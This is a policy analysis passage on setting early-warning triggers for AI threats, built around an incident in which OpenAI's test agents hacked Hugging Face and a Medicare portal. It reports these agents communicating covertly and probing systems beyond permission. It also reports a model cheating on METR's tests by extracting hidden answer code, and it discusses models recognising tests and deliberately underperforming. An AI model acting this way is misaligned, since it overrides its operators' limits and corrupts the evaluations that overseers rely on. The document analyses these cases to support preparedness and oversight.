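| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | 46 after |

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had run the attack from start to finish, but the company did not know which model was involved or who was behind the attack. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement as it would have reported any other. OpenAI later wrote that its own security team had found the unusual activity. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* treats it as unclear whether OpenAI would have identified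 the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. Hugging Face had published its account three days before OpenAI's alert, so it is hard to tell how long OpenAI would have taken to identify the attack on its own.

The obvious defence was to stop the test, which OpenAI could probably have done within hours, with nothing to build. Counting from late May, it had about six weeks of warning. The defence still came too late, because nobody had agreed beforehand that a signal of this kind meant stopping.

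After the outage in early July, the security team removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the damaged service, which happened to wipe the message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access again. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. Axios quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

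A fair judgement of the staff who let the test continue would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. A company that stopped every test at the first oddity would do very little testing. But OpenAI later found that agents had communicated without permission and attempted to probe surrounding systems more and more often during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the attack. A rising rate is a better signpost than a single odd event. This one was available before the attack, but OpenAI measured it afterwards, using monitoring it had improved with lessons from the investigation.

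Hugging Face had a different problem with lead time. Its analysts wanted AI models to help them work through more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried commercial models, which refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The analysts switched to an open-weight model on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The company now advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it. Having a model ready is a generic defence, useful against any intruder, and most of its lead time is preparation that an organisation can do when there is no incident.

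### The pauses and the new alarm rule

OpenAI immediately stopped its models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored access one workload at a time. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, 39 days after it had linked its agents to the attack.

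The announcement attributed the slowdown to both the attack and signs that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, so the attack alone may not explain the length of the delay. Still, the dates give a rough lead time for tightening security in a research environment. Some training could resume after two weeks, but the largest run had to wait more than five. A significant number of other workloads were still waiting on 18 August.

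*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused, stopping training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, which it had disclosed in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause only six months earlier, so it seems to have paused in response to actual incidents when a hypothetical threshold no longer required it to.

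Outsiders could not have used these pauses as a signal, however, because OpenAI announced its two-week pause only after it had ended. Even the US government depended on the company choosing to tell it. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily when it delayed Astra in early August (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

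OpenAI's new rule for alarms is the most useful change for anyone designing triggers. The company aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up worrying activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This amounts to a trigger with a lead time of about an hour, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on 27 June it seems to have fallen on whoever wanted to pause.

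The rule relies on monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds roughly 20 percent to the computing it covers. The rule also depends on the system rating the alarm as serious. An improvised message board might not have looked like a breach of a critical boundary in June, and if it hadn't, the new rule would not have stopped the test either.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The warning took much longer in a second case. On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered the access in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

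Most of the delay was in detection, which took between 44 and 74 days, depending on when in August the discovery came. OpenAI told the government 10 to 40 days after that. An official who relied on the company's notice could not have started checking the portal, changing credentials or informing patients until September, even if all those steps had been prepared in advance.

A company may have good reasons to investigate before it notifies anyone. For example, The Record noted that in early accounts of the Hugging Face attack, the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face's systems, so another platform reading them in July could not have been sure which weakness to look for. But weak evidence can justify actions that require few resources, as on Haasnoot and colleagues' scale for sea level. A short early notice that something may have happened would be enough for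 an agency to preserve its records and check its logs.

The Medicare access also came 23 days before the Hugging Face intrusion. If OpenAI had noticed the access at the time, it would have had another reason to stop and look at what its agents were doing.

### Testing the criteria for raising an alarm

A government could shorten such delays by requiring companies to report incidents, but it would then have to define which ones count. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tests them on ten cases, most of them real and well documented.

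An assessor works through the criteria in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
2. Does existing law exclude the field, as it often does for military uses?
3. Is it one of a few events that always require escalation, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights or a developer losing control of its model?
4. Does it share a cause with other recent incidents, so that they should be assessed together?
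5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, and is the harm severe or catastrophic?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: countries need to coordinate | State-backed hackers using Claude for espionage; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; websites spreading disinformation to contaminate AI training data |
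| Alert: share information or offer support | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
| Discard: no international response | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin; military targeting systems; a school shooting after OpenAI allegedly failed to report a user's violent conversations |

The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI had an identifiable role, but less well for harm that builds up slowly. On a five-point scale, the deepfakes and the psychological harm reached no higher than level 3 in any category, and the fifth criterion requires level 4. Gomez and colleagues still count both as escalated because they judged the combined effect of many small harms to be severe. That is sensible, but another assessor using the same scale could have excluded them. Gomez and colleagues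 acknowledge that the exercise involved such judgement calls, and ten incidents are too few to cover every kind of risk.

The ricin plot shows a more serious limitation, because it was excluded when nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In a real emergency, investigators often establish the cause last, so checking for AI involvement first could exclude the biological cases in which an early alarm would be most useful. Assessors can attach a level of confidence to their answer, but this helps only if a low level is enough for the assessment to continue.

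The Hugging Face attack happened after this study, but we can still apply its criteria to the attack. Someone who knew what OpenAI knew would probably have escalated it at the third criterion, because a developer had lost control of its models. Based only on what Hugging Face knew on 16 July, the attack would have looked like a crime by somebody using AI, with limited damage, and might have led to an alert at most. The classification depended on facts that only the developer had. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry, meaning that developers can see most hazards early but have the least incentive to report them.

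### Why reporting laws miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues also compared their criteria with the European Union's AI Act and with California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. They found four design patterns that lead to under-detection.

Both SB 53 and the AI Act mostly require harm to have occurred before an event counts as an incident, which is their most important limitation for early warning. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, injury or property damage, and by then it is too late to protect the weights. All four kinds of "serious incident" in the AI Act involve actual harm, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. Gomez and colleagues consider only one clause in either law a working trigger without confirmed harm, the SB 53 clause about models that deceive their developer to get around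 its controls.

They contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report a single case of smallpox. They would use the same kind of automatic trigger for AI where there is little time to intervene, where severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and where no single party can see both the hazard and the damage. These conditions keep the list of triggers short, which matters because each one will produce some false alarms.

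Neither law seems to have clearly covered the Hugging Face attack. No injuries were reported, and lawyers could dispute whether stolen credentials and rebuilt servers count as property damage. The deception clause might apply if a regulator decided that the agents' hidden communication deceived OpenAI. The company published its findings anyway, but a trigger should not depend on voluntary disclosure.

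Another weakness is that the laws assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, any one of which might rate as moderate harm. The European rules for the financial sector (DORA) instead require banks to add up related computer incidents that share a cause. This would also be useful for AI agents. Besides the main attack, OpenAI (2026) found that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts in other tests. Each of these intrusions looks minor alone. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, so an authority that received all these reports together would have seen an industry-wide problem.

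The wording of some thresholds makes them hard to apply. A developer can't easily tell from its data whether it has infringed "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". SB 53's thresholds are precise, but they cover only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a smaller incident that they would miss, a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm. DORA's thresholds are lower and easier to check. They include disruption for more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries and losses above €100,000. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted more than a day, so it would have met at least the first of these if the rules had applied.

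Finally, the laws are written for separate events, but some harms are continuous. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger set off by any such harm would always be on. Gomez and colleagues propose measuring the normal rate and raising an alarm when it changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, then measure it continuously, and then set limits. So far they have published occasional figures based on different definitions.

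The same method might have helped with OpenAI's agents. If the company had tracked unauthorised communication during training and set a limit in advance, it could have stopped the run when the rising rate passed that limit, before anybody knew what the communication would lead to.

### When control counts as lost

"Loss of control" has no agreed definition, which makes it hard to use as a trigger for an AI emergency, even though it seems a natural one. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed the definitions in use and warned that the confusion could lead to both false alarms and missed warnings.

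Whether the Hugging Face attack counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. A US Senate bill's definition covers any AI system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended, so a government using it would have declared a loss of control in July. A statement by international experts requires systems to be outside anyone's control and to pose catastrophic risks. The attack does not meet that definition, because the two companies contained the agents within days.

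Stix and colleagues suggest three degrees of loss of control, based on how much damage an event does and how hard it is to stop. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, while *strict* loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. To separate the first two, they use the threshold of economic damage at which US agencies define an event as national-level. The Hugging Face attack was almost certainly a deviation.

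This scale is useful for describing what happened, but it is dangerous as a trigger for preparation. A government that starts preparing only at the second degree will start when the damage is already great and the system is already hard to stop. It would do better to treat deviations as signposts and start preparing when they become more frequent or harder to contain.

### What a government would need to be able to do

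Someone must also be able to respond when an alarm is raised. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examines what a government would need to be able to do in many different AI crises, without estimating how likely each one is. Mengesha also proposed the registry of if-then plans. This study and the stress test came from the same research programme, run by Arcadia Impact, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

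Defence planners have long worked this way. A capability here is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off a model that a company has deployed. The researchers collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control, seizure of power with AI, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario for each of the eight combinations. They did this to avoid a bias that affected US emergency planners, who based a list of national capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism.

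For each combination of scenario and capability, the raters ask whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

The results are preliminary, and the team describes the numbers as illustrative. It has rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating itself instead of asking a panel of experts. The scenarios also fit very fast AI progress better than slow progress, so anyone who doubts progress will be that fast would have reason to discount them.

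In loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential at the same time. If that finding holds, partial preparation is worth much less than it appears. If a government needs 12 capabilities and each has a 90 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 work is 0.9¹², or about 28 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 54 percent.

The finding also affects lead time. If a government develops the 12 capabilities in parallel, the full response is ready only when the slowest one is. Eleven might be ready in three months, but if the twelfth needs a new law that takes 18 months, the trigger has to come 18 months before the full response is needed.

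The government is unlikely to fill the gap by improvising. In loss-of-control scenarios, 62 percent of the pairs involved a capability that the government would need but could not put together in time. The figure was 57 percent for seizures of power. It was lower for biology (38 percent) and cyberattacks (36 percent), where existing health and security agencies could do part of the work.

The ratings are also relevant to choosing between general and specific measures. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries were useful in more scenarios than almost anything else, but mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for cutting off a deployed model. Mobilising institutions is a general defence that a government can start now at little cost, for instance by naming a lead agency for each type of crisis. Cutting off a model is much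 more specific, and requires legal powers and technical access that a government may not want to acquire without a strong reason.

Mengesha and colleagues do not say what such a reason would be. Their method identifies what a government should have, but not when it should invest in measures it may never need. They call this a deliberate choice and a real limit. They recommend reviewing the scenarios at signposts agreed in advance, but don't name any.

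In July the companies contained the incident themselves. Hugging Face removed the intruders, and OpenAI stopped the tests and restricted access to the main model. No government had to find the computers or order anyone to switch them off. If an unknown group had been running an open-weight model on rented machines, there would have been no company in OpenAI's position to shut it down.

### Whether an incident comes too late

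An incident comes too late to trigger protection for its own victims. Hugging Face did not learn who had attacked it until ten days after the intrusion began, and Australia received its notice after 84 days. But an incident can still give everyone else an early warning. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and expected many outside models, including open ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

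The lag between leading and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how early. If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as they do on AISI's cyber tasks, people could start running similar agents without a developer's safeguards at some point between about mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. The technical report appeared 46 days after the attack, so a defender who waited for the details would have had as little as 11 weeks to prepare. That is enough time to install updates, change credentials and set up an AI model for investigating attacks, but far too little for a measure like the US rules on DNA screening, with their lead time of 29 months.

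One advantage of incidents over tests of a model's abilities is that people believe them. Anthropic struggled to persuade others with ambiguous biology results, whereas two leading developers stopped some of their most valuable work within weeks of these attacks. But serious incidents, like extreme floods, are too rare to show how fast the danger is growing.

Minor incidents and near misses are more common and come earlier, so they would make better triggers for slow measures. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame, which encourages people to report them. According to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI rules require such reports. If such a rule had existed, OpenAI's observations in late May might have reached a regulator six weeks before the attack, provided the team had recognised them as a near miss.

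Companies would have reason to resist. By the time OpenAI published a fairly candid account of the Hugging Face attack, several state attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents and Alabama's had issued a subpoena. Investigators may be right to ask whether OpenAI was negligent, but a developer that expects a subpoena after every report will be inclined to classify the next strange message board as a technical fault.

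## Setting a trigger for an AI threat, worked through with numbers

In none of the four AI cases had anyone agreed in advance on a measured value that would trigger work on a particular defence early enough to finish it. The small, illustrative plan below tries to set such a value for AI-enabled attacks on hospital networks. A real planner would have to replace its round figures with measured ones.

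### An illustrative plan for hospitals

A hypothetical regional hospital group fears AI agents that can break into a network and spread between machines faster than staff can react. As in the Dutch plans, each measure works up to a tipping point, and the next must be ready by then.

The signpost is the longest hacking task that an open-weight model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by the hours a human expert would need. AISI already uses this measure for leading models. The hospitals watch open-weight models because criminals can run them without safeguards. A national testing body publishes the value every month.

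| Measure | Type | Lead time | Adequate until the signpost reaches | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested backups, practice in working on paper, a shared response team | Generic | Start now | 10 hours | Each hospital's chief executive |
| Isolation software that cuts off any machine behaving oddly | Tailored | 3 months | 40 hours | The group's head of security |
| A rebuilt network, with wards, records and equipment in separate zones | Tailored | 12 months | Unknown | The health minister |

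The lead times include up to a month for noticing that the signpost has crossed a trigger. To estimate the tipping points, the group could pay testers to attack a copy of its network with increasingly capable models and record when the defences fail.

Each measure has one named decision-maker. The minister decides on the rebuild because the hospitals can't pay for it themselves. The minister also promises to release the money when the signpost reaches the trigger.

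### The trigger for a signpost that doubles

If the sea rises by the same amount each year, planners can find a trigger by taking the level they must be ready for and subtracting the rise expected while they prepare. For a signpost that keeps doubling, they need to divide that level by two for each doubling expected in that time.

Suppose the signpost stands at T and doubles every d months. After t months it will have reached T × 2^(t/d). If the defences fail at X, the warning time is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left:

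warning time = d × log₂(X ÷ T).

The warning time has to be at least as long as the lead time, L. Rearranging gives the highest safe trigger:

T ≤ X × 2^(−L/d).

The signpost doubles every 4 months, so it doubles three times during the defence's 12-month lead time. The trigger can therefore be no higher than one-eighth of the value at which the existing defences fail. The hospitals need the rebuilt network by the time the signpost reaches 40 hours, so the minister has to order it by the time the signpost reaches 5 hours.

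| Doubling time | Trigger for the isolation software (needed by 10 hours) | Trigger for the rebuild (needed by 40 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 59% of 10 hours = 5.9 hours | 12.5% of 40 hours = 5 hours |
| 8 months | 77% of 10 hours = 7.7 hours | 35% of 40 hours = 14.1 hours |

AISI's estimate for leading models went from 8 months to 4.7, so both rows are plausible.

At the faster pace, the minister has to order the rebuild a month before the head of security orders the isolation software, even though the hospitals will need the software eight months before the rebuild. At the slower pace, the head of security orders the software first, and the minister can wait another seven months. A pathways map shows the order in which measures take over, but people may have to start them in a different order.

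A wrong guess about the doubling time can make the rebuild late or early. If the minister waits for 14.1 hours and the signpost turns out to double every 4 months, she gets only 6 months of warning and the rebuild finishes 6 months late. If she acts at 5 hours and the signpost doubles every 8 months, the rebuild is ready a year early. Dewar and colleagues advise using the earliest plausible failure, which supports assuming the shorter doubling time.

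Infrequent checks also do more harm than they would on the Thames. If the testing body published its results every six months instead of every month, the lead time could grow by five months, and the trigger for the rebuild would fall from 5 hours to 2.1. If a measure took 29 months, as the US rules on DNA screening did, and the signpost doubled every 4 months, the trigger would have to be about 1/150 of the failure value. At that level planners could hardly tell a growing threat from no threat, so they would do better to start the measure without waiting for a trigger.

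### Three readings of one model

The formula is useful only if somebody can measure the signpost. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, got three very different answers when it tried to measure something similar, the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

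| How METR counted the cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

If time horizons double every 4 months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours represents about 18 months of progress. On the lowest reading, the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR considers none of the three readings robust. It relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

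Even the standard reading would be too imprecise for the hospitals. If their signpost had the same interval, from 5 to 40 hours, the minister could not tell whether it had only just reached the trigger or the defences had already failed. METR's interval for an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was narrower, from 75 to 350 minutes, which is a little over two doublings, compared with three for GPT-5.6 Sol.

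It's unclear whether a hospital should count cheating as failure, since a model that breaks into its test environment has shown some of the skill the hospital fears. Planners should decide how to count cheating before a reading arrives, because afterwards people will be tempted to choose whichever method supports their view. Sometimes the choice won't matter. All three of METR's readings, for example, would have set off a 5-hour trigger.

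METR's independence is limited too. It tested the model under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Models that recognise a test

A reading can also be wrong because the model recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of six models. For every model, the classifier could separate test prompts from prompts typical of real use, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

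Recognising a test does not necessarily change the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews mixed evidence on this. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. But Knecht and colleagues found that saying they are being tested has little effect on what reasoning models do. The review also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

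Anthropic tried suppressing the internal signals that Claude Opus 4.6 uses to recognise tests. According to the company's account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased the model's cooperation with harmful instructions and had limited effects on most other tests. Anthropic concluded that the model might be somewhat easier to misuse in practice than it appeared in evaluations.

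The error can go in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The hospitals' signpost measures ability, so their main worry would be a model that deliberately does badly, which would make the reading too low and delay the alarm. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers have observed models doing this in experiments.

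METR finds it reassuring that OpenAI detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's open misconduct, because this suggests that the company would also notice something worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

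### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

The formula assumes steady doubling. If a new model leaps past both the trigger and the tipping point, there is no warning at all.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) argues that a model's ability at a particular task can change abruptly after a small increase in size or training, even though its average error falls gradually during training. Tests of a half-trained model therefore give limited assurance about the finished one. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users asked them to work step by step.

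Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps may come from how researchers score models, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its success rate on each step rises from 60 to 80 to 95 percent, its chance of completing the task rises from 0.6 to 11 to 60 percent. Counting only completed tasks can therefore make steady improvement on each step look like a sudden jump.

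Success on single steps is therefore a better signpost, because it starts to rise earlier. But hospitals could still see a sudden rise in successful attacks even if the models' underlying skill improves smoothly, because a criminal also has to complete every step of an attack.

Evidence from ordinary work suggests that AI is improving gradually. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI output on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based task. In a "crashing wave", models would quickly go from nearly always failing at tasks of a certain length to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they would improve at short and long tasks together. The researchers found mostly a rising tide. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, success on tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours rose from roughly 60 percent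 to over 70. Models were only about 7 percentage points less likely to succeed at a task ten times as long.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) also describes the overall trend as "steady rather than sudden" and concludes that institutions can plan for it. That may be right for employment policy, but the workers were not judging long chains of hacking steps. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that success on METR's software tasks falls much more steeply as the tasks get longer.

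Their data also show that the speed of progress depends on the measure. The failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve, while the length of task that models complete at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. With a 12-month lead time, a doubling time of 2.7 months would put the trigger at about 1/22 of the failure value. Planners have to use the same measure for the doubling time and the tipping point, or the formula will give the wrong trigger.

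Combining many tests also smooths out the jumps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on one scale, on which the best ones improved by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Even this trend may have changed, since all the models that raised the record after October 2024 were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. A combined index helps estimate the general pace, but a hospital needs to know about models' hacking ability, which may improve faster or slower than the average.

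### The rise on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. People can solve all of them. At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 7.8 percent, and on 24 July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that Opus 5 had scored 30.2 percent. By 3 September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

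The score doubled almost seven times in under six months. Suppose a defence would fail once a model scored 50 percent, and planners had set the trigger at one-eighth of that, 6.25 percent, to get 12 months of warning. GPT-5.6 Sol would have reached the trigger, and Astra passed 50 percent within ten weeks of METR's 26 June report on Sol.

The scoring exaggerates the jump somewhat. Each level's score is the square of the model's efficiency compared with a person's, so a model that needs twice as many moves gets 25 percent and one that needs five times as many gets 4 percent. But this can't explain most of the rise, because the early models didn't finish most levels. A model that finished only the easy first level of every game, using five times as many moves as a person, would score about 0.3 percent.

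ARC Prize noticed that leading models tend either to understand a game or not, and that once they understand it, they play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change" in capability.

The test setup also affects the score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that letting GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old moves raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard setup to keep comparisons fair. With similar settings, Astra scored 99.9 percent on the private games. The standard setup is better for comparing companies, but planners should pay more attention to the best available setup, because a capable attacker would use it.

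Planners can allow for jumps by adding a margin to the lead time. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend. If the minister allowed for a jump of that size, she would plan for 19 months instead of 12, and the trigger for the rebuild would fall from 5 hours to about 1.5.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Such a low trigger will cause more false alarms. How many to accept depends on what the measure costs and how much harm it would prevent.

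Suppose the rebuild costs $10 million and would prevent $100 million of damage if an attack came. If the probability of an attack is p, doing nothing costs p × $100 million on average. The rebuild is worth its cost when

probability of harm > cost of the measure ÷ loss it prevents,

which in this case means above 10 percent. At a probability just above that, the money would be wasted about nine times out of ten, but spending it would still be reasonable.

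A measure may prevent much less than the whole loss. Anterola and colleagues point out that an attacker can often get in by more than one route, such as a deceptive e-mail or a software flaw. If the e-mail works 20 percent of the time and the software flaw 10 percent, independently of each other, the chance that at least one works is 28 percent. Halving the chance for the software flaw lowers the total only to 24 percent, which removes about one-seventh of the risk. A $10 million measure that did this would be worthwhile only if the probability of a $100 million loss without it were above 70 percent.

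Side benefits make a measure easier to justify. The rebuild would also obstruct human attackers, and if that were worth $4 million to the hospitals, they would need only a 6 percent probability of an AI attack to justify the rebuild. Generic measures are worth buying on weak evidence for the same reason.

The rule compares acting now with not acting at all. If the minister could learn more next month and still finish in time, she would do better to wait, so the rule is most useful at the trigger, when further delay would make the rebuild late. Experts don't need to agree on a probability. Even if their estimates range from 15 to 60 percent, all of them should support the rebuild.

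Unreliable measurements are another reason to lower the trigger. The top of METR's standard interval for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 3.5 times the central estimate. If the minister allowed for an error of that size as well as a seven-month jump, the trigger for the rebuild would be about 25 minutes. AISI measured 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and models have improved a great deal since, so open-weight models have probably passed 25 minutes. On these figures, the minister should start the rebuild now if she thinks an attack is more than 10 percent likely.

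### The evidence dilemma

Politicians may be reluctant to spend money on such uncertain evidence. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early and waiting too long for proof. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, but major laws typically take years. Developers also keep much of the relevant evidence to themselves.

Governments can ease the dilemma by deciding on cheap steps separately from expensive ones. A design for the rebuilt network might cost $500,000, which the minister could justify on much weaker evidence than the full $10 million. She could also discard a poor design, whereas a poor law might stay in force for years. However, someone must eventually decide whether to spend the $10 million, and the evidence may be no clearer by then. For example, METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol was wider than its interval for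 the older model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, went further in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), arguing that people should not expect an agreed signal that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas, is close. He drew on a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone usually reported it, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke rarely did. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to react, because everybody knows that the others have heard it too.

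The reaction to ARC-AGI-3 supports him. Its designers wanted to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI, but they said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. When Astra closed that gap on their test, they called it meaningful progress, did not claim that Astra was AGI, and began planning harder tests. A score can't serve as an agreed alarm if the test's own designers say it doesn't settle whether a system is AGI.

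One reply is that people can create an alarm in advance. In Austin, 50 hospital admissions a day could serve as a signal to stay at home because the city had already published the number and explained what each stage meant. People who disagree about AI will also disagree about where to set a trigger, so setting one in advance partly moves the argument to an earlier date. But they may find it easier to agree then because, as Karnofsky argued, a sceptic can accept a trigger that he expects nobody to reach.

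The hospitals also need much less than Yudkowsky was looking for. They want a signal for one kind of attack, and only the people in the plan have to accept it. After their agents broke into other organisations' systems, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training without waiting for an industry-wide alarm. But the minister may need support from colleagues who don't believe in the threat, and then the signal would have to convince them too, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised.

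### Three ways to gain time

Suppose the minister misses the 5-hour trigger and learns of the threat only when the signpost reaches 20 hours. With a doubling time of 4 months, the existing defences will fail in 4 months, but the rebuild takes 12, so the hospitals face an 8-month gap in protection.

| Remedy | Example | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier signpost | Watch leading models instead of open-weight ones | 4 to 7 months |
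| Shorter lead time | Finish the designs and contracts in advance | 6 months |
| Slower spread | Developers restrict access to new models | 3 months |

The figures for an earlier signpost are AISI's estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best ones on cyber tasks. The other two are illustrative.

Watching leading models costs little if AISI already tests them, but it increases the risk of a false alarm, because the minister would be acting on an ability that criminals do not yet have. It would also give less warning than the table suggests if criminals got around a leading model's safeguards.

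If the hospitals prepare the designs and contracts, they will pay for work they may never use. But this remedy does not depend on an accurate reading, and it saves the same six months if a new model makes a sudden jump. It also lets the minister wait for better evidence, because with a lead time of six months the trigger for the rebuild rises from 5 hours to 14.1 hours.

The hospitals can't slow the spread of AI models, but developers can by restricting access. Anterola and colleagues assign each type of release a multiplier for its expected harm relative to public access through a developer's servers. The multiplier is below 1 for restricted access but can be above 1 for open weights. A single developer that publishes the weights of a comparable model can therefore cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. But restraint can help a great deal while it lasts. If it lengthened the doubling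 time from 4 months to 8, the minister would have 8 months left instead of 4.

An earlier signpost and a shorter lead time would together gain 10 to 13 months, which would close the gap without help from developers. If the hospitals could do only one, they should probably shorten the lead time, because that would still help if the readings were as unreliable as METR's were for GPT-5.6 Sol.
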